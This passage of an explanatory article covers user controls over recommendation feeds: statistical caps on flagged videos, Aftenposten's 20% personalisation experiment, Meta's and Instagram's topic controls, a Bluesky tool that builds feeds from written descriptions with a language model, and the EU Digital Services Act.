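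n ÷ (n + 1) × average share of flagged items + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for one more user who flags everything. With a cap of 5% and records from 99 users, the average flagged share in the records can be at most 4.04%. With 999 users it can be 4.9%, because a larger sample needs a smaller safety margin.

The mathematics then guarantees that new users will get no more than 5% unwanted items on average, provided they resemble the users in the records. The guarantee doesn't apply to each individual, so half the users could get no unwanted items and the other half 10%.

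A strict threshold may leave too few items to fill a page. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos that the person has already seen and did not flag. In an offline test on a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, this kept the share of flagged videos at or below each target, but only if the person had spent some time on the replacement videos when they first appeared. Without that condition, the share could exceed the target, because people sometimes skip a video the first time and flag it the second.

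Replacing videos preserved more ranking quality, measured by NDCG, than removing them, but both versions removed some new videos that people would have watched. The cap can also make a feed narrower, since it swaps unfamiliar videos for familiar ones. Because everyone has the same threshold, people who flag often make the system stricter than it needs to be for everyone else.

Recommenders that learned from flags as well as positive signals did no better in this test. They had to replace more videos to meet the same cap, probably because there were too few flags to learn from.

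### A newspaper that personalises a fifth of the score

A more modest remedy is to limit how much a person's history counts, which the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten has tested on real readers. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, call this approach "controlled personalisation". Editors place the first four front-page stories and three or four others by hand, and choose the pool of articles from which an algorithm fills the remaining places.

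The ordinary algorithm gives half its weight to an article's popularity, a quarter to its recency and news value, and a quarter to how often people who see it click on it. The new version adds a prediction for each reader, which comes from matrix factorisation:

new score = 0.8 × ordinary score + 0.2 × personal score

A major story with an ordinary score of 90 and a personal score of 10 would get a combined score of 74. A chess column with scores of 60 and 100 would get 68, so the major story would rank above it even for a chess fan with almost no predicted interest in that story. A middling story with scores of 70 and 10 would get 58 and rank below the column.

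The experiment ran for 34 days from 30 November 2023, with about 58,000 subscribers who used the paper on their phones.

| | Ordinary ranking | With 20% personal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles seen that readers clicked on | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles shown per day, all readers together | 142 | 245 |
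| Share of a reader's clicks that went to popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Concentration of articles shown, by section (Gini) | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Concentration of clicks, by section (Gini) | 0.552 | 0.542 |

The click rate rose by 14.6%, mainly because readers scrolled past fewer articles, as they clicked only 1.2% more often. They did not leave the articles they opened any sooner, so the extra clicks do not seem to come from clickbait.

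Holzleitner and colleagues expect a better-informed readership in the long run, but their figures for sections combine all readers. If sports fans saw more sport and theatre fans saw more theatre, the overall spread across sections could improve while each person's range shrank. The experiment is good evidence that diversity increased across the readership as a whole, but it does not show whether it increased for individual readers.

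The old ranking also relied heavily on popularity, so almost any personal element would have spread reading across more articles. Half of the researchers work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten. The newspaper adopted the system after the test. The test covered only one weight, so it doesn't show what a weight of 60% would do.

### Telling a feed what to show

Ranking methods require no effort from users, but they rely on guesses about what each person would want. Several platforms now let people state their preferences directly. According to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), Facebook began to accept written instructions in October 2026. Users can see a list of topics the system has inferred from their activity, add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot in their own words what they want. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos.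 When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

Meta promises that recommendations "will update in real time". But Trattner points out that the company also says it combines the instructions with its existing signals. Adding a topic gives it extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

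Meta's earlier controls were also temporary. Meta said the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons it introduced in 2022 would "temporarily" raise or lower the ranking score of a post and others like it, according to Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. Facebook now labels these buttons "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can use a public post to ask the algorithm for something, such as more posts during live basketball games, and the request lasts for three days (PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*).

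Instagram has a similar list of topics. It began as a test in Reels in October 2025 and later reached the Explore page and the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Instagram also offers a reset, which clears a person's recommendations without making them unfollow anyone. Personalisation then starts again from what they do next, so someone who keeps the same habits may get much the same feed. TikTok lets people adjust how often they see a topic and filter out keywords, but Trattner notes that its topic settings do not remove any subject completely.

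A request that expires suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series until the weekend, but not a recovering gambler, who would have to keep renewing it.

### Feeds that people write themselves

A Princeton project, *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), went further and left out engagement history. It built a tool for the social network Bluesky that turns a written description into a feed. A language model first suggests accounts, searches and existing feeds to draw on, and rules about what to include or avoid. The user can edit all of these. The tool then collects recent posts, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10 against the rules. Posts that score 0 are removed, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

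Fifteen people used the tool for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds, 15 of which had instructions to leave something out. One person wanted a researcher's academic posts without the political ones, which is hard to do by blocking accounts or keywords. Another liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would fill up with similar ones.

The researchers had seven people check posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions. The raters judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and thought the tool should have excluded another 7%. The tool was useful but far from exact. It used GPT-4o, which is old by now, and a newer model might follow instructions better.

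The main drawback was the effort required. Four participants put in a lot of work and thought it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after a few edits. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. Some participants could not put their tastes into words, including one who wanted posts to match their sense of humour. Others felt uneasy about writing the rules down. One said ordinary feeds also create an echo chamber, but "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules".

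All but one of the participants were academics, and there was no comparison group. Some said they found sources they would not have come across elsewhere, but the study did not measure whether their reading became more varied. A person who writes "no conservative outlets" will get a narrower feed by choice.

### How many people use the controls

Platform specialists at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues estimated that only a few per cent of users use most ranking controls. Use of the simplest kind was higher in the Kuaishou records, where De Toni and colleagues found that about 29% of the sampled users flagged at least one video in a month. Even among those users, 60% flagged fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and 96% flagged fewer than one in 100. A user in that 60% who watched the median of 4,623 videos flagged at most four.

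Facebook had the same difficulty with its buttons. Meta (2022) said they gave it far fewer data points than likes and other interactions, which "generate billions of examples".

Part of the reason may be that the buttons take effort. On Kuaishou, flagging a video takes several taps, while skipping it takes one. People may also have learned to expect little from the buttons. About 8% of the Kuaishou users who flagged videos later saw one of those videos again. In the Princeton study, one participant said that asking Twitter for less of something had made no difference. Another found that Twitter's "not interested" button worked well. But on Bluesky, the same participant had muted 30 keywords to avoid politics and still saw political posts.

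A service cannot easily work out what the majority of users, who don't flag anything, would have flagged. On Kuaishou, people watched about the same proportion of the videos they flagged as of those they didn't. A single, clearly labelled switch may attract more people than a set of finer controls. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 24% of participants had already chosen the chronological feed, though all participants were active users who had agreed to join a study.

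### Whether a removal should outlast later clicks

If someone removes a topic and then clicks on a post about it, the service has to decide which action to follow. Trattner argues that it should follow the removal, and asks why "what we did last month" should count for more than a deliberate request today.

Suppose that removing a topic lowers its score by 20 points and that each video on the topic the person finishes raises it by 1. After 20 videos, perhaps over a fortnight of occasional lapses, the removal has no effect left. If the service instead treats the removal as a filter, watching those 20 videos does not undo it.

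Trattner sets out three requirements. A pause or removal should stay in force for its stated duration unless the user changes it. People should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile. The service should explain what it will show instead, such as posts from followed accounts, chosen topics or popular content. He would let "show less" remain a softer request whose effect adapts to later behaviour, as long as people know this.

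His argument is strongest for the gambler, because the removal was meant to guard against the impulse to click on a betting tip. It also applies to the person whose friend was ill, who may click on one more article out of relief without wanting to see many more. For both people, the later click is weak evidence of a change of mind.

People change their minds and forget their settings. Someone who shuts out news about a war during a bad week may not remember two years later why they never see any. Giving the filter a time limit helps, and so would a reminder when it expires. Topics also overlap, so a filter on "illness" might hide the news that the local hospital is closing. Filters miss some posts too. One that recognises 95% of posts about betting would still let through one in 20. Trattner accepts that classification will be imperfect and wants services to show users how their requests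 have been interpreted, so that users can correct mistakes.

Trattner proposes testing whether the controls work as promised. An auditor could remove a topic, keep clicking, and record whether the topic returns early. The test would be cheap to run with automated accounts and would show whether the control works, but not whether people are better off for using it. He also warns that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

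### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people some control over recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order items, users must be able to choose and change the order directly. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

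Neither article requires a reset or specifies how long a removal should last. A list of the most popular posts would satisfy Article 38's requirement for an unprofiled option. Article 38 also does not make that option the default, so its effect depends on how many people look for the option.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are closer to what Trattner wants. They recommend that young users be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. Platforms do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether a platform has met its legal duty to protect minors. Trattner would extend the principle of lasting effects to adults.

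Courts have also begun to address whether users' choices persist. In October 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a first-instance ruling against Meta in Amsterdam. The court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach and to stop switching people back to the profiled ones. The order protects a person's choice of feed, which is simpler than protecting their choice to stop seeing a topic.

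A further law, the Digital Fairness Act, may cover unfair personalisation. It was still in preparation in mid-November 2026, so it imposes no duties yet.

### What replaces a personalised feed

A service that stops using someone's history must still rank its items somehow, and the new ranking may be worse. This concern is well founded when the service shows a list of its most popular items instead. Aftenposten's ordinary ranking showed its readers 142 different articles a day in total, compared with 245 with a little personalisation. Netflix's researchers also estimated that, by one measure, ranking by popularity would concentrate viewing on fewer titles.

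Both results describe all users together. For one person, a list of the most popular items can be more varied than a personalised one, as it was for the Spotify listeners who had never played a podcast. Popularity bias harms niche writers and musicians more reliably than it narrows what any one reader or listener gets.

The evidence on whether chronological feeds improve content quality is mixed. In the 2020 election experiment, Facebook users with a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources but less incivility. On X, the chronological feed contained more posts by news organisations than the algorithmic feed did.

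People use chronological feeds less. In Meta's 2020 experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to El Malki and colleagues. The feeds may have been worse, or people may have stopped when they had seen enough, and it is unclear which from time spent alone. Some people prefer chronological feeds. One participant in the Princeton study tried a custom feed but went back to the accounts they followed, because those accounts had written most of the posts they liked.

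Services could also offer partly personalised feeds, so that people don't have to choose between a fully personalised feed and none. Aftenposten kept four-fifths of the score the same for everyone, and readers still found articles with less scrolling. A platform could let people choose how much of the score is personalised, and including zero as an option would meet the requirement in Article 38.
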